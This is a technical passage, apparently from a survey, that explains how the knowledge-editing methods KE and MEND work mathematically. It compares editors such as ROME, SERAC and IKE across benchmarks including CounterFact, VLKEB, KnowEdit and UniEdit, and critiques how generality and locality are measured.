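*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) introduced KE. Its editor takes as input a text made up of the question, the model's old answer and the new answer, joined by separators. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes text token by token in both directions, condenses this input into one vector. For each weight matrix $W$, five small networks turn that vector into a number $\eta$ and four lists of numbers. Two of the lists, $r$ and $r'$, have one entry per row of $W$, and the other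 two, $c$ and $c'$, have one per column.

KE also computes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ and combines it with these outputs:

$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\big(M \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L} + B\big), \qquad M = r\,\operatorname{softmax}(c)^T, \qquad B = r'\operatorname{softmax}(c')^T$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and softmax turns a list into positive numbers that add up to 1. The factor $\sigma(\eta)$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate: near 0, the matrix hardly changes. $M$ rescales the gradient, and $B$ is an offset that KE adds to it. (The paper writes the products in $M$ and $B$ in the opposite order, which would give matrices of the wrong shape.)

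For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, the editor outputs 3,073 numbers instead of 589,824, but this gives it less control over the gradient. $M$ multiplies the gradient entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $r_i$ times the $j$-th entry of $\operatorname{softmax}(c)$, so it can only rescale whole rows and whole columns.

With $\phi$ for the editor's weights and $\theta' = \theta + \Delta\theta$ for the edited model's, the training objective for each example edit is

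$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{P}} -\log p_{\theta'}(y_e \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{O}} \mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x')\big] \le m$$

$\mathcal{P}$ contains the edited question and any paraphrases, and $\mathcal{O}$ contains other questions. The sum on the left rewards reliability and generality, and the limit $m$ protects locality. Gradient descent can't enforce such a limit directly, so De Cao and colleagues add the excess over $m$ to the loss, multiplied by a factor that grows while the editor exceeds the limit. During training, they also shrink $m$ by a fifth whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90% of the edits, until $m$ reaches a small final value.

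De Cao and colleagues tested KE on zsRE with BART-base, a model with 139 million weights:

| Method | Edited questions (%) | Human-written paraphrases (%) | Other answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 98.8 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.7 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| KE with a limit on weight distance | 99.1 | 99.2 | 46.7 |
| KE | 94.7 | 92.1 | 98.7 |
| KE trained with paraphrases | 94.1 | 94.5 | 98.6 |
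| The same, repeated until the edit works | 99.6 | 97.1 | 97.7 |

KE's advantage here is locality. Fine-tuning all layers handled paraphrases slightly better but changed about a third of the other answers. In the third row, a limit on how far the weights move replaces the KL limit, and more than half of the other answers changed. This supports the point that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of the damage it does.

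Training on paraphrases made a bigger difference in fact-checking, where the model judges whether a claim is true. It raised KE's accuracy on paraphrased claims from 82.7% to 95.3%, while fine-tuning the first layer reached only 42.2%.

KE's weight changes hardly resemble the gradient they start from, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.02, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning. But a version of KE without the gradient learned about ten times more slowly on fact-checking and never reached usable scores on question answering. The gradient therefore seems to be useful to KE but to need heavy changes. De Cao and colleagues caution, however, that cosine similarities tend toward zero anyway when there are so many weights.

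### Why one token's gradient has rank one

MEND's editor takes the gradient as input instead of the text of the correction. The gradient for a $d \times d$ weight matrix has $d^2$ entries, or 100 million when $d$ is 10,000, roughly the value of $d$ in the largest models Mitchell and colleagues considered. Even a simple linear map from that gradient to a rank-one weight change would need $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion. MEND's editor needs far fewer because the gradient for one token contains much less information than its number of entries suggests.

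Suppose a layer receives a vector $u$ and computes $a = Wu$, so that $a_i = \sum_j W_{ij}u_j$. Let $\delta_i = \partial L / \partial a_i$ stand for the effect of the layer's $i$-th output on the loss. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only that output, and it does so in proportion to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^T$$

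The gradient is a column times a row, so every row of it is a multiple of $u$. That is what rank one means. As an invented example, take $u = (2, 1)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$:

$$\nabla_W L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is −2 times the first. Raising the top left weight by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.02 and the loss by $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$, which matches the gradient of 1 in the top left entry.

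When $d$ is 10,000, $u$ and $\delta$ together have 20,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in the full gradient. There is no saving for a 2-by-2 matrix, since $2d$ and $d^2$ are both 4. The usual gradient calculation already produces $u$ and $\delta$.

The full gradient is the sum of one such product for each token in the prompt and its answer. MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the results, so its weight change can have a rank of 10 or even 100. KE uses a single rank-one mask $M$ for all the tokens together.

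### From the gradient to the edit

MEND joins the two vectors into one list $q = [u; \delta]$ of $2d$ numbers and passes it through a small network with two steps:

$$h = q + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1q + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g(q) = h + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_2 \odot U_2V_2h + o_2\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each product $UV$ of two narrow matrices takes the place of one large matrix, which keeps the editor small. Weight matrices of the same shape share one editor network, and the scales $s$ and offsets $o$ adapt it to each layer. The first half of the output is a new vector $\tilde{u}$ and the second half is a new vector $\tilde{\delta}$. For one token, the edited matrix is

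$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^T$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. If the editor returned $u$ and $\delta$ unchanged, this would be an ordinary fine-tuning step.

For any other input $v$, the layer's output changes by $-\alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,(\tilde{u}^Tv)$. So $\tilde{u}$ determines which inputs the edit affects and how strongly, and $\tilde{\delta}$ determines the direction in which their outputs move. In the invented example, an unmodified gradient step would not change the output for $v = (1, -2)$, because $u^Tv = 2 - 2 = 0$. A good editor should produce a $\tilde{u}$ that has a large dot product with inputs from paraphrases and a dot product near zero with inputs from unrelated questions. ROME uses the factor $C^{-1}$ for a similar purpose, but calculates it from Wikipedia text instead of learning it from example edits.

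Each training step works as follows:

1. Take an example edit $(x_e, y_e)$, a paraphrase $x'$ with its answer $y'$, and an unrelated input $x_{loc}$.
2. Compute the gradient for the edit on the original model, pass it through the editor and apply the resulting weight change.
3. Calculate two losses with the edited weights $\theta_e$:

$$L_e = -\log p_{\theta_e}(y' \mid x'), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big]$$

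4. Adjust the editor to lower $c_e L_e + L_{loc}$, with $c_e = 0.1$, and return to the original model for the next example.

The term $L_e$ promotes generality, because it falls only when the model gives the new answer to a paraphrase. The term $L_{loc}$, the same KL penalty as in fine-tuning, preserves locality. The edited question supplies the gradient but doesn't appear in either loss. The edit is still reliable, because a change that corrects the paraphrase will nearly always correct the original wording too.

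With $c_e = 0.1$, a paraphrase whose new answer has a probability of 1% adds only 0.46 to the total loss. An editor that fixed the paraphrase but increased the KL divergence on the unrelated input by more than 0.46 would raise the total.

Both losses also use teacher forcing. For question answering, $L_{loc}$ compares the two models only at the tokens of a known answer. Training therefore never measures what the edited model writes when it generates text freely.

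### The 2021 results

Mitchell and colleagues compared the two editors on single edits. Edit success again combines reliability and generality:

| Model | Weights | Task | KE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | Fact-checking | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| BART-base | 139 million | zsRE | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| distilGPT-2 | 82 million | Continuing a text | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Continuing a text | 0.00 | 0.81 |
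| GPT-J | 6 billion | Continuing a text | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | zsRE | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | zsRE | 0.04 | 0.89 |

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) notes that the BART-base test scored whole answers, not separate tokens, which makes the 0.98 more impressive. But BART-base had already been trained on zsRE questions, and plain fine-tuning reached 0.96 and ENN 0.99, so the test hardly separates the methods.

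On T5-XXL, MEND's edit success was far higher than KE's but only 0.02 higher than plain fine-tuning's. Its lead over fine-tuning was much larger on T5-XL (0.30) and GPT-Neo (0.26). MEND also damaged the two large GPT models less than fine-tuning did, raising perplexity by 0.057 on GPT-Neo and 0.031 on GPT-J. KE raised it by 0.137 and 0.068, even though almost none of its edits worked.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest two reasons for KE's failure. Its editor doesn't receive the gradient, which would indicate which weights matter, so it has to compute weight changes from the text alone. A rank-one mask and offset may also be too simple for the ten-token answers in the text-continuation task. The second reason is consistent with KE's poor results even on distilGPT-2, a small model, but it doesn't explain the failure on T5-XL, where the answers were as short as those KE handled well on BART-base.

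KE may also have had too little training. De Cao and colleagues had trained it with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and, for question answering, 256 examples per step, while Mitchell and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ and 10 examples. Mitchell and colleagues' settings worked well enough for BART-base but may not have been enough for larger models. Meng and colleagues later trained KE on zsRE for GPT-2 XL, which is about ten times the size of BART-base, and it correctly answered 92.4% of the edited questions and 90.0% of the paraphrases. KE also scored better in a later benchmark, so the 0.04 doesn't show a limit of the method.

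Two details of MEND's setup turned out to be essential for some edits. The first is identity initialization. The matrices $U_1$ and $U_2$ start at zero, so an untrained editor returns its input unchanged and training begins close to an ordinary gradient step. The second is input normalization, which rescales each entry of $u$ and $\delta$ to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the edit training set. Without it, the sizes of these inputs can differ by several orders of magnitude. Mitchell and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time:

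| Version of MEND | distilGPT-2: edit success | distilGPT-2: perplexity increase | BART-base on zsRE: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.86 | 0.225 | over 0.99 |
| No input normalization | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
| No identity initialization | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |
| Separate editor for every matrix | 0.86 | 0.195 | over 0.99 |
| Transforms only the smaller of $u$ and $\delta$ | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 |

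Removing either part also made training take about ten times as long, but on zsRE, edit success fell by at most about 0.05. The smaller differences in the last column may be noise, because every experiment used a single random seed and the full version scored 0.98 in the main results and over 0.99 here. The zsRE edits again seem too easy to show which parts of an editor matter.

Edit success also depends on which weights are changed. MEND changes feed-forward matrices in the last few layers. When Mitchell and colleagues had it change attention matrices instead, edit success on GPT-J fell from 0.88 to 0.54. *HiEdit* (2026) uses MEND-style editors but adds another network that selects the layers to change for each edit.

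### The editor learns the edits it trains on

An editor's generality score depends heavily on how closely its training paraphrases resemble the test paraphrases. In the zsRE experiments, the same process produced both. De Cao and colleagues translated each question into German and back to get up to 25 rewordings, and Mitchell and colleagues used rewordings of this kind for training and testing.

Two further choices made the test easier. De Cao and colleagues discarded any generated paraphrase that the base model answered differently from the original question. This removed cases like T5-small's conflicting answers to "Who is the prime minister of India?" and "Who is India's PM?", where an edit is most likely to miss the paraphrase. They also split zsRE again so that the test set contained the same kinds of relation as the training set, which the dataset's makers had deliberately avoided.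 As a result, an editor tested on a new birthplace had probably been trained on many other birthplaces.

Meng and colleagues measured how much this matters. They tested KE and MEND on GPT-2 XL twice, first with editors trained to continue Wikipedia passages and then with editors trained on the dataset used in the test:

| Editor | zsRE paraphrases, passage training (%) | zsRE paraphrases, zsRE training (%) | CounterFact paraphrases, passage training (%) | CounterFact paraphrases, CounterFact training (%) |
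|---|---|---|---|---|
| KE | 61.4 | 90.0 | 75.4 | 95.8 |
| MEND | 65.3 | 99.3 | 65.4 | 97.0 |

Both editors beat ROME's 88.1% on zsRE paraphrases when trained on zsRE, but fell well short of it when trained on passages. The result of a comparison between MEND and ROME therefore depends on whether the tester had suitable training edits for MEND, which ROME doesn't need.

Training on CounterFact made the edits more general but cut the neighborhood score from 37.9% to 5.5% for MEND and from 30.9% to 6.9% for KE. Both editors had learned to make the model give the new answer to nearly every similar prompt.

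Individual examples show the same weakness. After a MEND edit that made Opel the maker of the Astra, the model T5-large still named the right makers of the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Mitchell and colleagues blame the random choice of unrelated inputs in training and suggest using harder, more similar questions. A later test of their memory-based method, SERAC, supports this idea. When Chen and colleagues added similar but unrelated questions to its training data, SERAC became much better at preserving other facts about the edited subject.

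Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, changed the other half of the loss by replacing the paraphrases in $L_e$ with questions that require an inference from the new fact. For example, one training text says that an invented man, Adam Jacobson, was born in the U.S., and a question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this editor answered 56.7% of such questions correctly. An otherwise identical editor trained on paraphrases answered 10.6% correctly, barely more than the unedited model's 8.0%. MEND's weakness on these questions therefore comes largely from the use of paraphrases in its loss.

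But the new skill was also narrow. A version that edited more layers scored 64.0% on familiar kinds of question and 17.7% when both the real-world entities and the relations were absent from its training. With the new fact in the prompt instead, the same model got 51.9% of those unfamiliar questions right, so it had most of the knowledge it needed. Liu and colleagues then used an editor about 20 times larger and 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000. The score on familiar questions rose to 98.5%, but the score on unfamiliar ones barely changed, at 17.8%. More training of the same kind seems to improve the kinds of edits the editor has practiced without teaching it a general way to make the model draw the consequences of a new fact.

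### An editor for one set of weights

A trained editor is also fitted to the weights of its base model. The vectors $u$ and $\delta$ and the averages and variances that MEND uses to normalize them all depend on those weights. Every training step starts from the same original model, so the editor is never trained on a model that already contains an edit. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) describes both KE and MEND as "strictly tied to the weights of the starting model".

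This is not a problem in single editing, because the tester restores those weights after every edit. But a new version of the base model needs a newly trained editor. By contrast, one SERAC editor worked with T5 models of several sizes. Mitchell and colleagues thought it possible in theory to train one MEND editor for several models at once.

Repeated edits move the model away from the weights on which the editor was trained. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, report that such editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits, each applied to the model left by the last one, so that it learns to edit changed weights. The loss also covers the edits made shortly before, which trains the editor not to overwrite them.

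Newer weight-generating networks take whole documents as input. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes two of them, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, which turn a text into a low-rank weight change (a LoRA adapter) in one pass, without computing a gradient. The adapter stays separate from the frozen base model. *Internalizer* (2026) reduces the dependence on one base model by sharing most of its network across all of them. Only thin input and output layers are specific to each base model, so moving to a new one takes little compute.

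More documents would still require more adapters. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine several documents into one adapter of fixed size. They found that merging the network's internal vectors before turning them into weights worked better than merging the finished weight changes.

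## Results when each edit is tested immediately

After a single edit with most methods, the model gives the new answer to the edited question almost every time. The methods differ much more in how often they change answers that should stay the same. Two comparisons show this, one using CounterFact and the text model GPT-J, and the other using models that answer questions about pictures.

### CounterFact: scores and probability margins

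Zheng and colleagues compared IKE with three parameter-update methods on the same 2,000 CounterFact edits. They also ran a plain prompt, which states the new fact without demonstrations. "Lead" is the average probability margin, in percentage points:

| Method | Edited prompts: score (%) | Lead | Paraphrases: score (%) | Lead | Neighborhood: score (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.2 | −7.4 | 15.9 | −7.5 | 83.2 | 7.4 |
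| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 67.0 | 11.9 | −48.6 |
| MEND | 90.4 | 53.9 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 57.6 | −3.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| Plain prompt | 99.7 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 32.9 | 37.9 | −2.8 |
| IKE | 100 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 64.5 | 77.0 | 35.2 |

Every method succeeds on at least 90% of the edited prompts, but neighborhood scores range from 11.9% to 78.5%. ROME has the best combination of scores, with IKE close behind. The scores for fine-tuning and ROME look reliable because they are all within two points of those Meng and colleagues found on GPT-J.

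The lead is more informative than the scores, which count only which of two answers is more probable. For edited prompts and paraphrases, the lead is the average of $P(o^*) - P(o)$, and for neighborhood prompts it is the average of $P(o) - P(o^*)$, so a positive lead is always good. Since no probability can be negative, the new answer's average probability is at least as large as its average lead. ROME's lead on edited prompts is 99.4 points, so GPT-J nearly always writes the new answer to them. With the plain prompt, the new answer is more probable for 91.0% of the paraphrases, but its average lead is only 32.9 points, so the model may often write something else.

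A stricter test by Yao and colleagues, which required the new answer to be the model's most likely output, supports this reading. On CounterFact paraphrases, ROME's score fell from 99.6% to 86.6%, and IKE's fell from 95.2% to 72.7%.

Zheng and colleagues report that IKE gains 30 points in specificity over ROME, but that figure is the difference in neighborhood lead (35.2 against 5.0). On the neighborhood score itself, IKE is 1.5 points behind ROME. IKE's lead is also far above the unedited model's 7.4, although the stated goal was to keep predictions on unrelated prompts close to the original ones. The demonstrations probably cause the increase, because they show the model that a short answer comes next and some of them contain the old answer.

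Neighborhood prompts always concern other subjects, so Zheng and colleagues ran a separate check on the edited subject's other facts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, "Rome" shouldn't become a likely answer to who designed the tower. They divided the new answer's probability under the edited relation by its average probability under other relations:

$$\frac{P(o^* \mid s, r)}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\,P(o^* \mid s, r')}$$

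A ratio close to 1 means the model connects the new answer with the subject in general. The ratio was below 1.1 for 24.1% of edits with ROME, 19.5% with fine-tuning, 1.7% with IKE and 1.0% with the plain prompt. ROME did worst on this measure despite having the best neighborhood score. This fits its design, since ROME stores the new value under a key that any question about the subject can produce.

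### VLKEB: changing what a model sees in a picture

*VLKEB* covers five vision-language models with 3.8 to 9.7 billion weights: BLIP2-OPT, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. Each edit changes what the model identifies in a picture. For example, after one edit the model should identify a photo of Wichita Falls as Fort Smith.

The pictures come from a knowledge graph that links photos to people, places and other entities. The researchers paired each entity with one that shares many of its relations, so that a city replaces a city, and had GPT write the questions. They used 5,000 edits for training and 3,174 for testing. Besides portability, they measured five things:

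| Measure | Picture | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited one | The edited one |
| Text generality | The edited one | A rewording |
| Image generality | Another photo of the same thing | The edited one |
| Text locality | None | A random question from Natural Questions |
| Image locality | A similar photo of something else | A similar question |

This design is stricter than that of its predecessor, MMEdit, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2023). MMEdit used computer-generated pictures to test image generality and easier picture questions to test image locality. Its formula also measured generality by whether the edited model's answers matched its own answer to the edited question, so a failed edit could pass if the model repeated the same wrong answer.

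The VLKEB results below are the lowest and highest scores across the five models, in percent. One version of fine-tuning trains a layer of the language model, and the other trains part of the model that processes pictures.

| Method | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language | 97.9–99.8 | 95.7–99.4 | 95.5–99.4 | 71.1–90.2 | 19.9–37.2 |
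| Fine-tuning, vision | 97.2–100 | 84.9–99.1 | 62.3–99.2 | about 100 | 5.3–50.1 |
| KE | 89.1–99.1 | 88.4–98.7 | 88.6–98.7 | 55.8–77.4 | 12.2–52.6 |
| MEND | 98.5–99.5 | 98.2–99.4 | 94.3–99.5 | 97.8–99.6 | 78.7–92.7 |
| SERAC | 96.0–99.9 | 95.7–99.8 | 96.0–99.9 | 99.9–100 | 0.8–4.5 |
| IKE | 99.0–100 | 98.9–99.9 | 99.0–100 | 58.0–70.1 | 9.7–16.6 |

Of the 30 combinations of method and model, 28 have a reliability of at least 95%, and 27 reach that level on text generality. The exceptions are KE on two models and vision fine-tuning on MiniGPT-4.

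*VLKEB* attributes these near-perfect scores to the test itself. SERAC's memory holds only one correction, IKE's prompt always contains the right one, and a parameter-update method has only one new answer to fit. The language models could already handle reworded questions, and their vision components could already match different photos of the same thing. In the benchmark's later tests, fine-tuning became less reliable once edits accumulated, which supports the explanation for that method.

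The questions also make the generality test easy to pass. A typical pair is "What university is featured in the image?" and "Which educational institution is depicted in the picture?" Neither question names the subject, so a method can pass by giving the new answer to any question about what a picture shows, an error that only the locality tests would detect.

A single edit can still fail. Cheng and colleagues found that on MMEdit, MEND's reliability was 99.4% when it changed the language part of BLIP-2 but only 65.2% when it changed the vision part.

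### Why the methods differ on unrelated questions

SERAC's locality scores are the most extreme, at almost 100% for text and no more than 4.5% for similar pictures. In VLKEB, its classifier is based on BERT, which reads only text. A random question from Natural Questions is worded very differently from the edit, so the base model answers it as before. A question about a similar picture has nearly the same wording as the edited one, so the classifier sends it to the counterfactual model, which answers as if the edit applied.

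The same limitation raises SERAC's image generality score. Its classifier accepts another photo of the edited city because the question is the same, and it would accept a photo of a different city for the same reason. SERAC's image generality of 96% or more is therefore not evidence that it recognizes the city.

IKE puts the edit into every prompt, related or not. That alone changed 30% to 42% of the answers to random text questions, and far more when the picture resembled the edited one. The version of IKE in VLKEB also seems to lack retain demonstrations, an important part of the original method. The appendix to *VLKEB* describes only copy demonstrations, in which the prompt repeats the new fact. Without retain demonstrations, IKE's neighborhood score on CounterFact was only 11.5%, close to its image locality here. VLKEB therefore probably understates how well a complete IKE prompt would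 protect other answers.

MEND is the only method that does well on both kinds of locality. Its training penalizes changes to unrelated answers, so the editor learns to limit its changes. *VLKEB* also credits the detailed gradient information MEND receives for each token. The penalty probably matters more, and it works best when the unrelated training examples resemble the test questions.

Fine-tuning has no such penalty, and its side effects depend on which part of the model it changes. Training the vision part doesn't change answers to text-only questions, which don't use that part, but it makes similar pictures harder for the model to tell apart. Training a late language layer affects answers to both text-only questions and questions about pictures.

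*MMKE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for models that accept images, found a similar ranking in single editing. IKE had the best reliability and generality overall, SERAC and MEND had the best locality, and most methods preserved text answers better than answers about images. SERAC's strong locality on this benchmark suggests that its near-zero scores in VLKEB depend partly on how closely the test questions match the edits.

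### Text-only models

VLKEB's results carry over to text-only models only in part. Its edits all concern what a picture shows, whereas text edits cover many relations, and VLKEB doesn't include ROME. Yao and colleagues ran the same kind of single-edit test on GPT-J, with these results in percent:

| Method | zsRE: reliability | zsRE: generality | zsRE: locality | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: generality | CounterFact: locality |
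|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 54.7 | 49.2 | 37.2 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 1.0 |
| KE | 6.6 | 7.8 | 94.2 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 94.4 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 93.8 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |
| SERAC | 90.2 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 99.6 | 72.7 | 35.6 |

Text locality follows the same pattern in Yao and colleagues' zsRE tests as in VLKEB. Their locality questions also come from Natural Questions, and IKE kept 59.2% of those answers, within the 58% to 70% it kept in VLKEB. SERAC and MEND again kept nearly all of them. Reliability on CounterFact differs by no more than half a point among FT-L, SERAC, ROME and IKE, but their locality ranges from 1.0% to 98.9%.

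Near-perfect reliability is less consistent across methods and models. FT-L's poor score on zsRE is at least partly due to its faulty loss, but MEND and KE also missed many edits. On the 3-billion-weight model T5-XL, IKE's reliability on zsRE was only 67.0%. ROME's was only 22.2% on OPT-13B, although it reached 99.3% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. Yao and colleagues explain that ROME's formula requires inverting a matrix, which wasn't possible for OPT-13B.

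On T5-XL, MEND unexpectedly did better on paraphrases than on the edited questions themselves. It answered 89.8% of zsRE paraphrases correctly but only 78.8% of the edited questions, and on CounterFact the figures were 93.4% and 81.4%. A likely reason is that MEND's training loss covers the paraphrase but not the edited question, and a change that fixes one usually, but apparently not always, fixes the other.

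Harder unrelated questions lower the scores further. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-J about other attributes of the edited subject. They also tried "distracting" prompts, which put the edit in front of an unrelated question:

| Method | Other attributes kept (%) | Distracting prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| MEND | 73.5 | 33.0 |
| ROME | 78.9 | 50.4 |
| SERAC | 99.5 | 39.2 |
| IKE | 84.1 | 66.0 |

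SERAC does much worse on the distracting prompts, probably because its classifier finds the text of the edit inside the question. IKE does best on these prompts. Its normal prompts already contain the edit, so the test adds little new.

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a collection of six datasets called KnowEdit and tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat. Its "edit success" combines the edited question with its rewordings. The plain prompt here begins with "Imagine that":

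| Method | zsRE: success | zsRE: locality | Recent Wikidata facts: success | Recent: locality | Counterfactual Wikidata facts: success | Counterfactual: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.7 | 30.2 | 98.7 | 100 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Plain prompt | 66.0 | 23.1 | 60.7 | 33.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 |
| MEND | 96.7 | 92.8 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 80.0 | 94.4 |
| ROME | 96.8 | 53.7 | 97.2 | 54.8 | 98.6 | 52.0 |
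| FT-L | 53.9 | 73.4 | 55.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 50.5 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 89.8 | 100 | 64.3 | 100 | 76.8 |

FT-M, fine-tuning with the repaired loss, has the highest edit success on all three datasets but still changes more unrelated answers than MEND does.

ROME's locality on KnowEdit is only 52% to 55%, compared with 94% to 99% on GPT-J. The gap may arise partly because KnowEdit's locality questions include other facts about the edited subject, and ROME also did worse on such facts in the two GPT-J checks. The choice of model may also contribute.

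SERAC's 30.2% on zsRE is harder to explain. KnowEdit replaces zsRE's random locality questions with more closely related ones, which SERAC also handled badly in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests. But SERAC kept 99% to 100% on the two Wikidata datasets, so its training examples probably matter as much as the test questions.

The plain prompt succeeded 61% to 70% of the time, far below the 99.7% on CounterFact's edited prompts. The 2024 study suggests that the rate was lower because the prompt conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Stricter scoring must also have contributed, because an edit no longer passes just by making the new answer more probable than the old one.

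A newer benchmark makes generality much harder. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, built 311,000 test cases from Wikidata facts in 25 fields. Their generality questions combine rewordings with aliases, reversed relations and chains of several facts, so they overlap with portability. The results in percent were:

| Method | GPT-J: reliability | GPT-J: generality | GPT-J: locality | Llama 3.1 8B: reliability | Llama 3.1 8B: generality | Llama 3.1 8B: locality |
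|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.3 | 33.0 | 100 | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 57.3 | 91.3 | 100 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| ROME | 99.0 | 45.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 43.9 | 97.6 | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 33.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | 99.2 | 81.3 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 99.8 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

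On GPT-J, every method has a reliability of at least 99%, but generality ranges from 33.2% to 81.3%. Llama 3.1 scored 51.8% on generality before any edit, perhaps because the scoring gives credit for parts of an answer that are easy to guess. Compared with that unedited score, GRACE and ROME added essentially nothing, AlphaEdit added about three points, SERAC added 32, and IKE added 38.

The two memory-based methods with high generality also had the lowest locality on Llama 3.1. Chen and colleagues attribute both results to what these methods learn from examples, which helps them apply an edit widely but sometimes too widely. Chen and colleagues also found that longer chains of facts often made the locality questions easier, because such questions have less in common with the edit.

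UniEdit's overall average doesn't fully show this. The unedited Llama 3.1 averages 65.2 because an unchanged model has perfect locality. Zheng and colleagues instead used the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. On CounterFact, fine-tuning GPT-J scores 28.7 by that measure, whereas its ordinary average would be 69.4.

A locality test samples only a few questions, so it could miss damage to general abilities. A single edit seems to cause very little such damage. Lin and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, languages and programming. The model averaged 32.7 before editing and, after one edit, 33.3 with MEND, 32.5 with ROME and 32.8 with MEMIT. But one edit may still change the model's internal representations. Ren and colleagues found that one edit to the weights can shift a layer's output in many directions where it normally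 varies very little, and by more than that normal variation.

### Why KE works in VLKEB

KE's reliability of 89% to 99% in VLKEB is surprising because KE had failed on T5-XL, where Mitchell and colleagues reported an edit success of 0.03 and Yao and colleagues later measured a reliability of 3.0%. Most of the language models in VLKEB are more than twice as large as T5-XL, so model size can't explain the earlier failures.

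Training is a more likely explanation. VLKEB trained its KE editors for 30,000 steps at the original KE paper's learning rate, which is 30 times the rate Mitchell and colleagues used. VLKEB's edits are also more uniform, since they all change the model's answer about what a picture shows. An editor trained on 5,000 examples of this one task has less to learn than one that must handle birthplaces, employers and continents.

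KE may also have had more freedom to change the model in *VLKEB*'s tests. *VLKEB* attributes KE's weaker locality to the lack of a locality constraint in training, which MEND has. The original KE has one too. If *VLKEB*'s version dropped it, KE could make edits more easily but was also more likely to change other answers. The scores fit this explanation. In Yao and colleagues' tests, KE kept 94% to 96% of unrelated answers but almost never made the edit, so it barely changed the model. In *VLKEB*, it made nearly every edit but kept only 56% to 77% of unrelated text answers.

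VLKEB's implementation of KE also differs from the original in needing the edit as part of its input at test time, which is the reason the paper gives for leaving KE out of its test of accumulating edits. In the original design, the editor uses the edit once to compute a weight change, and afterward the model needs only the question. Recomputing the same change for each question would make no difference in single editing. But if the base model also received the text of the edit, KE would have had the same help as IKE. The paper's description doesn't make clear which of these happened.

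### How fair is the comparison?

The methods start with different information:

| Method | What it has when the question arrives | Examples it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Changed weights | The edit only |
| ROME | Changed weights | The edit, plus general statistics from Wikipedia |
| KE, MEND | Changed weights | An edit training set |
| SERAC | A memory with one edit, which may or may not apply | An edit training set |
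| IKE | The right edit, in the prompt | Demonstrations from an edit training set |
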